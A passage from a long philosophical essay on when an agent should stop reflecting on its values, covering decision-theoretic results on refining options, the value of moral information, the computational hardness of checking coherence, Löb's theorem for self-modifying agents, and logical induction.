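Many people are unsure whether moral realism is true. Gloor argues that if such a person wants to act morally and finds every option arbitrary, she has nothing to lose by reflecting further in case there is a truth to find. That holds only if delay does no harm, but the health fund, for example, pays for nothing while its director thinks. Someone who already has a conviction would give up something she values by reopening the question, so the possibility of realism gives her a reason to continue only in proportion to how likely she thinks realism is.

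Carlsmith used to think that idealizing subjectivism could serve as an interim view for people in this position. If realism is true and reflection reliably finds the truth, they should reflect. Even if reflection sometimes misses the truth, it is still their best attempt at finding it. If subjectivism is true, the result of reflection is the answer. He has since become less confident in this reasoning, partly because it assumes each person already has a well-defined procedure to carry out.

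## Decision theory: the expected gain from refining values

A director who can't tell whether her reflection will settle can still ask what the next round is worth. London and Mohseni answer this for one kind of reflection, in which an agent draws finer distinctions among her options and then decides how much she values each finer option. Their counterpart to Good's theorem is that a free round of this kind has positive expected value if the agent thinks it might reveal something.

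### Splitting an act

Leonard Savage's decision theory distinguishes the acts an agent can choose, the possible states of the world, and the outcomes that follow. London and Mohseni use a framework that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s, in which all of these are propositions, such as "I fund village care" or "there is an outbreak". The agent assigns a probability $P$ to every proposition she has in mind, and a utility $U$ to every one that isn't impossible. She can always describe an act in more detail by joining another proposition to it with "and".

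The director begins with a short list of acts that includes "fund village care" ($A$) and "buy vaccines for the towns". She then notices that she could provide village care by building clinics ($B_1$) or by sending nurses by car ($B_2$), so she replaces $A$ with two acts, $A \wedge B_1$ and $A \wedge B_2$. London and Mohseni call this a binary refinement. If there were five ways to provide village care, she could separate them in four refinements. She could also put "something I haven't thought of yet" on the list and split that, so the model covers new options as well as finer versions of old ones.

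Before she splits an act, she doesn't know which distinction she will draw or how she will value the results, but she has a probability distribution $\mu$ over the possibilities. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the utilities she would give the two new acts. Let $q$ be the probability that "fund village care" would turn out to mean clinics if she leaves it unsplit, as if she had signed an order for village care and let a contractor decide what to provide.

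The model makes two assumptions about $\mu$. The refinement reflection principle is

$$U_0(A) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\,q u_1 + (1-q) u_2\,\big]$$

which states formally that she can't expect to rate village care higher or lower on average after splitting it. The other assumption, refinement uncertainty, is that $\mu(u_1 \neq u_2) > 0$. In other words, she thinks it possible that the two versions differ in value.

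### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the director values village care at 10 and no other act on her list at more than that. She thinks there is an even chance that clinics and nurses differ, in which case one is worth 14 and the other 6, and the contractor is equally likely to provide either. Otherwise both are worth 10. This fits the reflection principle, because 14 and 6 average 10. If the versions differ, she will choose the better one and gain 4. If they don't, she gains nothing. The expected gain is

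$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times (14 - 10) + \tfrac{1}{2} \times (10 - 10) = 2$$

London and Mohseni's Theorem 4 generalizes this. If an agent splits an act that is at present her best (or tied for best), and both assumptions hold, then her best option after the split has a higher expected utility than her best option now. The proof begins with the fact that the larger of two numbers is never below a weighted average of them:

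$$\max\{u_1, u_2\} \;\ge\; q u_1 + (1-q) u_2$$

If $q$ is neither 0 nor 1, the two sides are equal only when $u_1 = u_2$. The agent thinks $u_1$ and $u_2$ might differ, so the left side is strictly larger in expectation. By the reflection principle, the expectation of the right side is $U_0(A)$, the value of her best option before the split. After the split she can choose either part, so her best option is worth at least $\max\{u_1, u_2\}$. The split therefore raises the expected value of her best option.

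Free evidence sometimes has no value, but here the gain must be positive because the agent can pick the better of the two parts instead of receiving an average of them.

The director gains from a finer distinction only if she can act on it. If she splits village care into "village care in a wet year" and "village care in a dry year", the distinction is real but gives her no new choice. London and Mohseni avoid this problem by counting only finer *acts*, and they note that an agent may be able to imagine finer distinctions than she can control. It also matters that she splits her best act. If town vaccines are worth 5 and she splits them into versions worth 7 and 3, her values become more detailed, but her best option is still village care at 10.

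Corollary 5 applies the theorem repeatedly. Writing $V_k$ for the value of the best option after $k$ splits, it states that

$$V_0 < \mathbb{E}[V_1] < \cdots < \mathbb{E}[V_k]$$

as long as every split meets the conditions of Theorem 4, so only a cost can give the agent a reason to stop.

### Adding a cost

Theorem 7 covers the cost rule when every round has the same cost and the gains shrink from round to round. Suppose the gains are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and each round costs 0.4.

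| Rounds | Gain from the last round | Total gain | Total cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 1.6 | 2.15 |

The agent should refine three times, for a net gain of 2.3. The proof is that shrinking gains must eventually fall below the cost and then stay below it. Every round before that point at least breaks even, and every round after it is a net loss. If even the first gain is smaller than the cost, the agent should act at once.

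The theorem treats the gains as numbers the agent knows at the start, although London and Mohseni define each one as an expectation given what she knows on reaching that round. What she finds in one round will usually change what she expects from the next. Suppose the second round is worth 1.7 if the first revealed a version worth 14, and 0.3 if it revealed two versions worth 10. The average is still 1, as in the table. But a director who committed to three rounds would, half the time, go through a second round with a cost of 0.4 and an expected gain of only 0.3. She does better if she compares gain and cost again after each round.

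Comparing gain with cost one round at a time is safe only if, once a round isn't worth its cost, no later round is either. Y. S. Chow and Herbert Robbins, who studied stopping problems in the early 1960s, called this the monotone case. They showed that looking one step ahead is then optimal, though the result needs some extra conditions if there is no last round. London and Mohseni's shrinking gains are a simple example.

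However, gains in their model need not shrink from one round to the next. Suppose each round costs 1. The director splits village care, worth 10, into permanent clinics worth 10.5 and mobile care worth 9.5, which are equally likely. This improves her best option by 0.5. She then splits mobile care into nurses by car, worth 14.5, and a touring hospital bus, worth 4.5, again equally likely. This improves her best option by another 4. Each split obeys the reflection principle, since the average value of the parts equals the value of the whole. If she foresaw gains of this size without knowing which distinctions would produce them, and followed a rule that considered only the next round, she would stop at once because 0.5 is less than 1, even though two rounds would have left her 2.5 ahead after costs.

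Looking two rounds ahead would solve this case, but not one in which the large gain comes in the third round. If the director knows the gains in advance, she should continue whenever, for some $n$, the next $n$ rounds together gain more than $nc$. If she doesn't, she has to consider what each round might reveal and what she would do next in each case, which is a much bigger calculation than the cost rule appears to require.

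London and Mohseni use shrinking gains to represent an agent who is running out of valuable distinctions. This is reasonable if the agent can draw the most valuable distinctions first, but the director couldn't, because she had to think of mobile care before she could distinguish between nurses and a hospital bus.

### A coherent agent who should keep going

The agent in this model starts out coherent. Her preferences satisfy Bolker's axioms, so a single probability function and a single utility function represent them, and nobody could lead her in a circle as with Francene and her holidays. She still expects to gain 2 by splitting village care, so being coherent is no reason to stop revising her values. London and Mohseni point out that the usual arguments for coherence, such as those about bets that guarantee a loss, assume the agent's utility function is already settled, so these arguments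 don't show that she was right to settle it.

The coherence rule also requires a fixed point, so whether it would stop her depends on what her refinement step includes. If she reviews only the judgements and principles she already has, the review will return "village care: 10" every time, so she will stop and forgo the 2.

A defender of wide reflective equilibrium could reply that the agent was never in equilibrium, because a wide review would already have included the difference between clinics and nurses. The model can represent this reply through London and Mohseni's "unbounded benchmark", an agent who has evaluated every possible refinement and whose list contains every act in the finest detail she can control. She has no acts left to split, so she should stop under both rules.

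I think the reply is right about the ideal, but a bounded agent can't use it. The director can't check her list against the complete one because she doesn't have the complete one. She has only $\mu$, her opinion about what further splitting might reveal. If she is certain that it would reveal nothing, she can stop under either rule. If she has any doubt about her best act, she can't be sure that she is at a fixed point, and a coherence rule that waits for certainty would keep her going however small the doubt. The cost rule takes the size of the doubt into account. If she gave the 14-and-6 result one chance in a thousand instead of one in two, the expected gain would be 0.004, a hundredth of the 0.4 that a round costs.

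Refinement can also help someone whose values are consistent but undecided. The director who can't choose between a weight of 0.4 and one of 0.8 is at a fixed point without a budget. Suppose town vaccines would save 500 lives and reach 1,000 villagers, while village care would save 300 lives and reach 6,000 villagers. Her choice seems to depend on the weight. She then splits village care into two options and finds that clinics would save 50 lives and reach 5,000 villagers, while nurses travelling by car would save 550 lives and reach 7,000 villagers. The nurses are better than vaccines on both values, so she can choose them without settling the weight.

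London and Mohseni's Theorem 9 states that a split will, with positive probability, reveal an option that is best by both values. But the theorem assumes that the agent's distribution already allows for such results, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. It shows that refinement could dissolve a dilemma, but not how often it will.

The same gain can arise between people, which matters if the agent is a committee. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they find that one wants the seeds and the other wants the rind. Theorem 11 concerns two people who begin with the same preferences over shares of a resource and then discover that it has two parts. If they might care about these parts to different degrees, both expect to do better by bargaining after the discovery than before it. In the best case, each gets everything she wants, which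 is twice what an even split would have given her.

Theorem 10 extends the idea to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, where Good's theorem can fail. When one player splits an act, the two may turn out to prefer the same version, and the expected total payoff at the best equilibrium rises. The theorem doesn't guarantee that each player gains. Its proof also uses stronger assumptions than the theorem states. The theorem rules out only perfectly opposed changes in the two players' payoffs, while the proof requires that the changes not be negatively correlated at all.

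### What moral information is worth

An agent can also keep the same list of options and learn how much weight her values deserve. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) calculate what this is worth. They define moral information as anything, whether an argument, an experience or an intuition, that should change a person's degree of belief in some fundamental moral claim. Its value is calculated in the same way as that of a weather forecast, as the expected value of her decision with the information minus the expected value without it.

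In the main example, the head of a foundation has 10 million dollars to give. If she spends it on malaria prevention, she expects to provide 100,000 years of healthy human life (quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs). If she spends it on campaigns against caged eggs, 380 million hens will live outside cages. She is 99 per cent sure that this has no moral value, and assigns a 1 per cent probability to the view that the improvement for each hen is worth a hundredth of a QALY. The egg campaigns therefore have an expected value of 38,000 QALYs, so she favours malaria prevention.

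Now suppose she could find out for certain which view is right. There is a 99 per cent chance that the answer would not change her decision, and a 1 per cent chance that she would switch to a grant worth 3.8 million QALYs, a gain of 3.7 million. The expected value of the information is 1 per cent of that gain, or 37,000 QALYs. Since malaria prevention provides a QALY for 100 dollars, she should be willing to pay up to 3.7 million dollars to find out which view is right before spending the 10 million.

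She can't become certain, but she might study the philosophical literature to see which view it favours. If she thinks the favoured view is right 90 per cent of the time, studying it is worth 23,263 QALYs by the book's calculation (23,400 without rounding). At 75 per cent reliability the figure is about 3,000. At 70 per cent it is zero, because she would give the money to malaria prevention even if the literature favoured the hens.

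That zero shows how this kind of reflection differs from splitting an act. When London and Mohseni's agent splits an act, she gets a better version of what she was going to choose anyway, whereas the head of the foundation gains from reflection only if she changes her mind about which grant is better.

The zero value also causes a problem for the cost rule in a case that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord don't consider. Suppose the head of the foundation can consult two independent sources, each 70 per cent reliable. One alone is worth nothing, but if both favour the hens, her credence rises from 1 per cent to about 5.2 per cent, which is enough to switch the grant. Together the two are worth 9,220 QALYs, or 922,000 dollars. If each costs 300,000 dollars and she applies the rule only one step ahead, she will reject the first source and never consult the second. She would do better to consult the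 first and pay for the second only if the first favours the hens. Her expected cost would be about 391,000 dollars, less than half of her expected gain. Gains that start at zero and then rise may be common in ethics, where a single argument rarely changes anybody's mind.

The book's other example is about time spent studying. Sophie, a student, can help her family by becoming a lawyer or help strangers by working for a charity. She is 95 per cent sure that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as equal benefits to strangers, and gives the remaining 5 per cent to the view that they matter equally. Given these numbers, she should be willing to spend up to a little over sixteen years of a forty-year career studying ethics, if that would make her certain. If she could learn nearly as much in three years, she should stop after three.

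MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest that an agent estimate the chance that more study will change her view by looking at how often study has changed it before, and how much difference the changes made. Christian Tarsney objected that such a record might show overconfidence instead of learning, since people may overreact to each new argument. *Moral Uncertainty* replies that overconfidence, conformity and attachment to the status quo also stop people from changing their views when they should. The record could therefore be wrong in either direction, and neither argument shows which error is larger.

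These calculations assume that the person knows how to choose under uncertainty and is unsure only about what is good. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, drops that assumption. Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 to her or trade it for an even chance of a mug worth 96. By expected utility theory, the gamble is worth 48, so she should take it. By a risk-averse theory that squares the probability of doing better, it is worth a quarter of 96, or 24, so she should pass. Rita gives each theory a probability of one half. An oracle offers to tell her for free which theory is correct.

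If she asks, she is equally likely to gamble or pass. The table gives the value of each choice under the two theories and under two ways of combining them.

| Choice | Expected utility | Risk-averse theory | Average of the two | Average, with each theory applied only where it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Pass | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

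On both theories, asking the oracle is worse than gambling. The ordinary average of the two theories' verdicts, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use in the hen example, also ranks the oracle last, so their conclusion about the value of moral information doesn't hold in general. Good's theorem doesn't apply to Rita because it requires certainty that the person will maximize expected utility, and she may not do so after hearing the answer.

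The last column shows Russell's remedy. Expected utility theory has no authority in the cases where it is false, so we should use it to evaluate only the cases where it is true, and do the same with its rival. If we ask the oracle, we then gamble where gambling is right (48) and pass where passing is right (32), for an average of 40.

The remedy can require an agent to turn down free factual information. Suppose Rico can have 23 for certain or a gamble that yields 23 if expected utility theory is correct. If the risk-averse theory is correct, the gamble's result depends on two coins, and its value under that theory is 22. Under Russell's method, he should refuse the gamble. But if he first learns how one of the coins landed, the risk-averse value becomes 24 after heads and 32 after tails, so he would accept in either case. Since learning about the coin would lead him to take a gamble that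 he now has reason to refuse, he should choose not to learn about it. As long as some risk-averse theory might be true, an agent can't always welcome both moral and factual information. Russell finds this puzzling and doesn't decide which of the two an agent should sometimes refuse.

London and Mohseni's theorem still holds, because their agent maximizes expected utility before and after she refines her values. But the theorem doesn't cover a refinement step that might change her attitude to risk.

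### Whose values measure the gain

The post *Value learners and wireheading* describes a delivery drone that has to bring someone a sandwich without knowing whether he is at home or at work. Its utility function is an even mixture of "deliver to home" and "deliver to work". The drone could find out where he is by giving up a little utility. By its present utility function, this would be a waste, because both deliveries are equally good. To deliver the sandwich properly, the drone has to evaluate its actions by the utility function it will have once it knows where he is.

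This is easy to accept for a drone, because the customer has an actual location and the later utility function reflects it. The health director's case can be harder. Suppose she rates village care at 10 and town vaccines at 9, and expects a month of reflection to move village care to either 14 or 6, with equal chances, while vaccines stay at 9. The reflection principle holds, because 14 and 6 average 10. Judged by her later values, her best option will be worth either 14 or 9, which averages 11.5, a gain of 1.5 over the 10 she would get without reflecting. Judged by her present values, she is equally likely to end up choosing village care, worth 10, or vaccines, worth 9, which averages 9.5, a loss of 0.5.

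The disagreement is general. Let $a_1$ be the option she would choose after reflecting. When reflection changes her valuations but not her list of options,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_0(a_1)\big] \;\le\; \max_a U_0(a) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a U_1(a)\big]$$

The left inequality holds because she can't do better by her present values than to choose what they rank highest. The right one follows from the reflection principle, by the same reasoning as in Good's theorem. Reflection therefore never produces a gain by her present values or a loss by her later ones, so her choice of measure fixes the sign of $\Delta_t$ before she looks at the details of the case.

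The right measure depends on whether she would be learning or only changing. If both sets of values are estimates of something else, such as what she would want if fully informed, and the later estimate uses more information, she should measure by the later one. If they aren't estimates of something else, she has no obvious reason to defer to her later self. One participant in the discussion of *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought* thinks that people misdescribe changes in their values as discoveries. If he tries escamoles, a dish of ant larvae, he discovers what they are like to eat, but he writes "My values have changed" about turning away from something he valued at an earlier age.

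The reflection principle can't settle which of these is happening. It excludes a drug that would make the director delighted with any budget, since she would expect it to raise all her valuations. But it allows a drug that would randomly make her either love or hate village care, and by her later values this drug is worth 1.5.

London and Mohseni therefore limit their claim to "more precise specification of commitments that an agent already endorses" and set aside the cases that L. A. Paul and Richard Pettigrew discuss. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul considers choices such as whether to become a parent. A person can't know beforehand what parenthood will be like for her, and it may change what she cares about. If Paul is right, such a person has no basis for the utilities that $\mu$ is supposed to contain, so she can't calculate an expected gain as judged by her later values.

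On Pettigrew's view in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the director can still choose rationally by taking a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. With two selves and equal weights, her month of reflection gains half of 1.5 and loses half of 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5. If the month costs 0.4, it is just worth doing, but it wouldn't be if she gave her later self less than 45 per cent of the weight. This gives the cost rule a definite number, but the weights express one of her values, which she might also revise.

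Averaging also requires a common scale, and an example in *Moral Uncertainty* shows how much can depend on it. Suppose that on an ordinary view one unit of human welfare matters 10,000 times as much as one unit of animal welfare, and that a rival view treats them as equal. We could reach the rival view by raising the value of animal welfare to 10,000 or by lowering the value of human welfare to 1. Suppose also that a donor can provide one unit of human welfare or 50 units of animal welfare, and gives the rival view a credence of 1 per cent. Certainty about which view is right is worth 4,900 to her if the rival view raises the value of animal welfare, but only 0.49 if it lowers the value of human welfare. If investigating costs 100, she should investigate in the first case and stop in the second. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord regard these as two different moral theories and leave the choice between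 them largely to moral argument. The donor would therefore have to do some moral reasoning before she could use the cost rule to decide whether to do more.

Refinement in London and Mohseni's narrow sense avoids most of these problems. In the first example, where clinics and nurses turned out to be worth either 14 and 6 or 10 each, village care as a whole stayed at 10 in every case. The director kept all her old comparisons and added one where she previously had no opinion. By her earlier values, the worst she could have done was waste the cost of the round. She can check that her old comparisons still hold by reviewing the ones she made before the split. If village care has fallen below town vaccines, she has changed an old comparison and needs a reason to think she learned something. Even if all the old comparisons hold, her new preference for nurses over clinics might be a whim. She could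 ask two deputies to compare nurses and clinics separately, and if they disagree with her and with each other, she should count on less than the full gain of 2.

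## The computational difficulty of checking that values are consistent

The coherence rule requires an agent's values to be consistent, but the deputy missed a contradiction between two of his principles in his yearly review. A more thorough review would have found it, though such a review could take longer than the age of the universe for an agent with enough commitments.

### Satisfiability

Suppose the director accepts four statements about Dorn, a remote village, and the nearest town:

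1. Dorn must have a clinic or a visiting nurse.
2. The fund can't pay for both the clinic and vaccines for the town.
3. The fund can't pay for both the nurse and vaccines for the town.
4. The town must have vaccines.

Two of these are values and two are facts about money. Any three can be true together, but all four can't, because paying for the vaccines leaves Dorn with neither a clinic nor a nurse. If she compared her commitments only two or three at a time, she would find no inconsistency.

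She can find the contradiction with a truth table. The three yes-or-no propositions (clinic, nurse, vaccines) have eight possible combinations of answers, and each combination makes at least one statement false. This is an example of what computer scientists call the satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether a list of statements built from yes-or-no propositions can all be true together.

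Each extra proposition doubles the size of the truth table. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak illustrated the difficulty with 138 independent propositions, whose truth table has $2^{138}$ rows, or about $3.5 \times 10^{41}$. A computer that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would still need more than 60 billion years, over four times the age of the universe. In an earlier paper, Cherniak (1983) complained that philosophers nearly always idealize the memory of the agents they describe, and gave W. V. Quine's model of human belief as an example. An agent with an ordinary memory couldn't keep all 138 propositions in mind at once.

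Truth tables are crude, so one naturally looks for a more efficient method. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the time grew with the cube of the number of propositions, for example, 138 propositions would take about 2.6 million steps. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can efficiently check a proposed solution that would prove the answer is yes. Satisfiability is in NP because one can go through the statements and check whether a proposed combination of truth values makes each one true.

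In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that an efficient method for satisfiability would give an efficient method for every other problem in NP. Problems in NP with this property are called NP-complete. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, note that researchers have identified many NP-complete problems but haven't found an efficient method for any of them. Most researchers therefore believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved this.

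A single workable budget is enough to prove that the director's commitments for this year are consistent, but to prove that they aren't, she may have to rule out every possible budget. Her deputy's principles also apply to future years, so he needs to know whether, in every situation that could arise, some budget would satisfy them all. He can't establish that by finding a workable budget for this year. His problem is at least as hard as satisfiability, and most computer scientists believe it is harder.

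Checking consistency remains hard when degrees of belief replace firm commitments. Suppose the director is 80 per cent sure that every village has a right to a clinic and 70 per cent sure that the fund must never go into debt. She should be at least 50 per cent sure that both are true, since the probability that at least one is false is at most 20 plus 30 per cent. If she is only 40 per cent sure, her beliefs break the laws of probability. A longer list is consistent if some probability distribution over the rows of the truth table gives all the stated probabilities. Deciding whether such a distribution exists is called probabilistic satisfiability, which Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved NP-complete in 1988. Ordinary satisfiability is the special case in which every stated probability is 1.

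This also makes Dellsén's definition of equilibrium harder to apply, because an agent may not have time to check that its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

### Degrees of coherence

An agent that can't make all its values agree might look for the set that fits together best. In Thagard and Verbeurgt's definition of this problem, the agent has to accept or reject each element in a set, such as moral principles and judgements about cases. Two elements that support each other have a positive constraint between them, which the agent satisfies by accepting both or rejecting both. Two that conflict have a negative constraint, which the agent satisfies by accepting exactly one. Each constraint has a weight, and the coherence $W$ of a set of choices is the total weight of the constraints they satisfy.

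This network has the same shape as one of their examples, with weights added. The director has two principles: "save the most lives" and "never close a village's only clinic". She also has two judgements about last year: that the fund was right to buy town vaccines, and that it was right to keep Dorn's clinic open.

| Pair | Constraint | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Most lives / never close a clinic | Negative | 2 |
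| Most lives / vaccines were right | Positive | 2 |
| Most lives / keeping Dorn's clinic was right | Positive | 1 |
| Never close a clinic / keeping Dorn's clinic was right | Positive | 3 |

If she accepts all four elements, she satisfies every constraint except the negative one, so $W$ is 6 out of a possible 8. Rejecting either principle would lower $W$ to 5, rejecting the judgement about vaccines would lower it to 4, and rejecting the one about Dorn would lower it to 2. If she reviews the elements one at a time, she will therefore keep all of them, so her values are a fixed point of that review even though her two principles conflict.

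They are not the global optimum, the best state by this measure. If she rejects both the clinic principle and the judgement about Dorn, $W$ rises to 7. She could find this improvement only by considering two changes at once, and in a larger network she might need to consider twenty.

She would also score 7 by doing the opposite, keeping the clinic principle and the judgement about Dorn while rejecting the other two elements. Swapping the accepted and rejected elements never changes $W$, because the constraints depend only on whether two elements get the same treatment. Thagard and Verbeurgt avoid the problem by giving some elements priority without guaranteeing that the agent will accept them. In science, these elements are the results of observation and experiment. Thagard and Verbeurgt concede that it is less obvious how to justify a coherence-based judgement in ethics, which leaves Brandt's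 objection about coherent fictions unanswered.

Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that finding the best set of choices is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Their proof uses MAX CUT, the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. If every constraint is negative and has the same weight, maximizing coherence is the same problem as MAX CUT, so any efficient method for maximizing coherence would also solve MAX CUT efficiently.

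The hard part is finding the best compromise. The director could quickly check whether she can satisfy every constraint. If she accepted "save the most lives", she would have to reject the clinic principle and accept both judgements, but then the constraint between the clinic principle and the judgement about Dorn would fail. The same constraint would fail if she started by rejecting "save the most lives". Since she has to break at least one constraint and the smallest weight is 1, she knows that the best possible score is 7. In a large network with many overlapping conflicts, there may be no such short argument.

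Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge that their constraints connect only pairs, so these networks also can't represent the contradiction among the four statements about Dorn, where no pair conflicts.

An agent also needs the right network before it can calculate anything. Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference*, tested whether language models could reconstruct a network from propositions in ordinary language. They generated the propositions from known networks, so they could check the models' answers. OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, all since superseded, reconstructed the network perfectly half of the time when it had few links. An agent has no known network of its real values to check against, and a missing link could hide the conflict it was looking for.

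### Why many cases are easier

NP-completeness concerns worst cases. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no efficient method solves *every* satisfiability problem, but a given agent's values may still be easy to check for consistency.

The director can check the four statements about Dorn without a truth table by starting with the vaccines, which she must buy. That rules out the clinic and the nurse, so the first statement fails. Programs called SAT solvers make forced deductions like these, guess when nothing is forced, and record why a guess failed so that they don't repeat the mistake. Engineers routinely use them to check chip designs with far more than 138 propositions.

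The difficulty of checking consistency depends more on how the propositions are connected than on how many there are. Suppose Cherniak's 138 propositions fell into 23 unrelated groups of six. The director could check each group with its own 64-row truth table, for a total of 1,472 rows instead of $3.5 \times 10^{41}$. Her opinions about clinics probably have little to do with her opinions about how to treat a friend. But general principles such as "save the most lives" connect the groups because they apply to many different cases, and philosophers hope to find such principles through reflective equilibrium.

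Thagard and Verbeurgt also report good results from approximate methods. One represents each element as a unit in a simple neural network and updates all the units together until their activations stop changing. Their program ECHO used this method on more than a dozen cases from the history of science and legal reasoning, some with over 150 propositions, and always settled in fewer than 200 cycles. A related program for finding analogies settled just as quickly with more than 400 units and 10,000 links. However, such networks are not generally guaranteed to settle, or to settle on the global optimum. The results are encouraging for scientific and legal arguments that someone had already written out as networks, but starting with a person's moral views is harder.

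Another method, adapted from work on MAX CUT, is guaranteed to find choices whose $W$ is, on average, at least 0.878 times the best possible. It also gives an upper limit on the best score, so the agent can estimate how much it might be missing. But values that score close to the best can still be very different from the best values. The director's two top-scoring sets of values had the same $W$ and differed on everything.

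The director will know whether her values are consistent for this year if a solver finds a budget that satisfies all her commitments or proves that none exists. If the solver is still running when the budget is due, she won't know, and the coherence rule doesn't specify how long to wait. Deciding that requires metareasoning, which is reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop.

### Proving that one's own reasoning is sound

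The director has a finite list of commitments, so she could in principle check every row to see whether they are consistent. An agent that wanted to lock in its values might want a stronger assurance that its own methods of reasoning will never lead it astray. If it insists on a proof, it faces a limit that more computing power can't remove.

Let $T$ be a formal system of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Kurt Gödel proved that if $T$ is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. Martin Löb later proved a more general result. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Then

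$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \quad \text{then } T \vdash \varphi$$

$T$ can prove "if $T$ can prove $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can already prove $\varphi$. When $\varphi$ is a contradiction, this gives Gödel's result that if $T$ could prove that it never proves a contradiction, it would prove one.

Löb's proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that is equivalent to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". Suppose $T$ proves $\psi$. Then it also proves "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". The proof of $\psi$ can be checked inside $T$, so $T$ proves "$T$ proves $\psi$", and therefore $\varphi$. All this reasoning can take place inside $T$, so $T$ proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$. If $T$ also proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, then it proves $\Box\psi \to \varphi$, which is equivalent to $\psi$. So $T$ proves $\psi$ and, by the earlier argument, $\varphi$.

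In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied what this means for an agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor. They wanted agents that would approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which would in turn do the same, like a pattern of tiles.

Suppose a program runs the health fund and pays for a project only if it can prove in $T$ that the project is safe. It must decide whether to hand over to a new version that follows the same rule. It can't predict which projects the new version will face, so it has to prove that any project the new version approves will be safe. Let $\varphi$ be the statement that a given project is safe, and let $\Box\varphi$ mean that $T$ proves $\varphi$. Since the new version approves a project only with a proof in $T$, the program needs $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ for every possible project. By Löb's theorem,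 it can prove this implication only for projects that it can already prove safe.

The program could approve a successor that used a weaker system, if $T$ was strong enough to prove that system sound. But that successor would need to choose a still weaker system for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but regarded them as only a partial solution.

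An agent that accepts high probability doesn't face the same obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong and sketch some positive results. They say an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self in any of a particular set of ways, which is close to self-endorsement.

Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses in advance a plan covering every situation it might meet. If outcomes depend only on what the agent does and not on how it thinks, it never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, because an equally good plan produces the same behaviour without self-modification. They call this result "not very satisfying". The theorem leaves out the problem of trusting a later self whose choices the agent can't predict, since this agent settles everything in one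 calculation.

An agent that makes its choices one at a time can get stuck. In an example from Demski and colleagues, someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again. The agent gets 10 dollars if it presses green both times, 5 dollars if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it is more than two-thirds sure that its other choice will be red, red is the better choice now. It may therefore press red twice, even though green twice would pay double. The director was in a similar position with her network, which she could improve only by changing two opinions together. Demski and colleagues' first theorem for this kind of agent assumes that it never falls into such a trap, and they describe the agent's resulting faith in its own decisions as "bold and unjustifiable".

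This is a problem for an agent that wants to be certain of its own reasoning before it makes the results permanent. It isn't a direct objection to the coherence rule, which doesn't require self-endorsement.

### Coherence in the limit

An agent that doesn't ask for proof must still deal with uncertainty about what its own commitments imply. Suppose someone asks the director how likely it is that the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7. Until she works it out, 10 per cent seems a sensible answer. But standard probability theory doesn't allow that answer, because the digit is a mathematical fact and the theory requires her to give every provable statement a probability of 1 and every refutable one a probability of 0. She can likewise learn more about what her principles imply for next year's budget just by thinking.

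Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, point out that no program can calculate a fully coherent set of probabilities for all the statements of a system like Peano arithmetic. Such probabilities would represent what a reasoner might believe after thinking forever. A program can produce probabilities that approach coherence as it runs, but this alone is a weak requirement. The program could still give a statement any probability until it found a proof, and then switch to 1, so its probabilities on a particular day wouldn't show whether it had been reasoning well.

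*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a stronger standard based on a market. Each statement is like a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true, and the agent's probability is the price at which it will buy or sell. Suppose the agent keeps pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader can buy a share every day, and once the agent has a proof and has to pay out, each new share earns the trader 50 cents. The trader exploits the market because its possible losses are limited but its gains aren't. An agent is a *logical inductor* if no trader using an efficient strategy can exploit it. Francene's losses from going around in a circle of holidays are similar, but a logical inductor only has to withstand traders with limited computing power.

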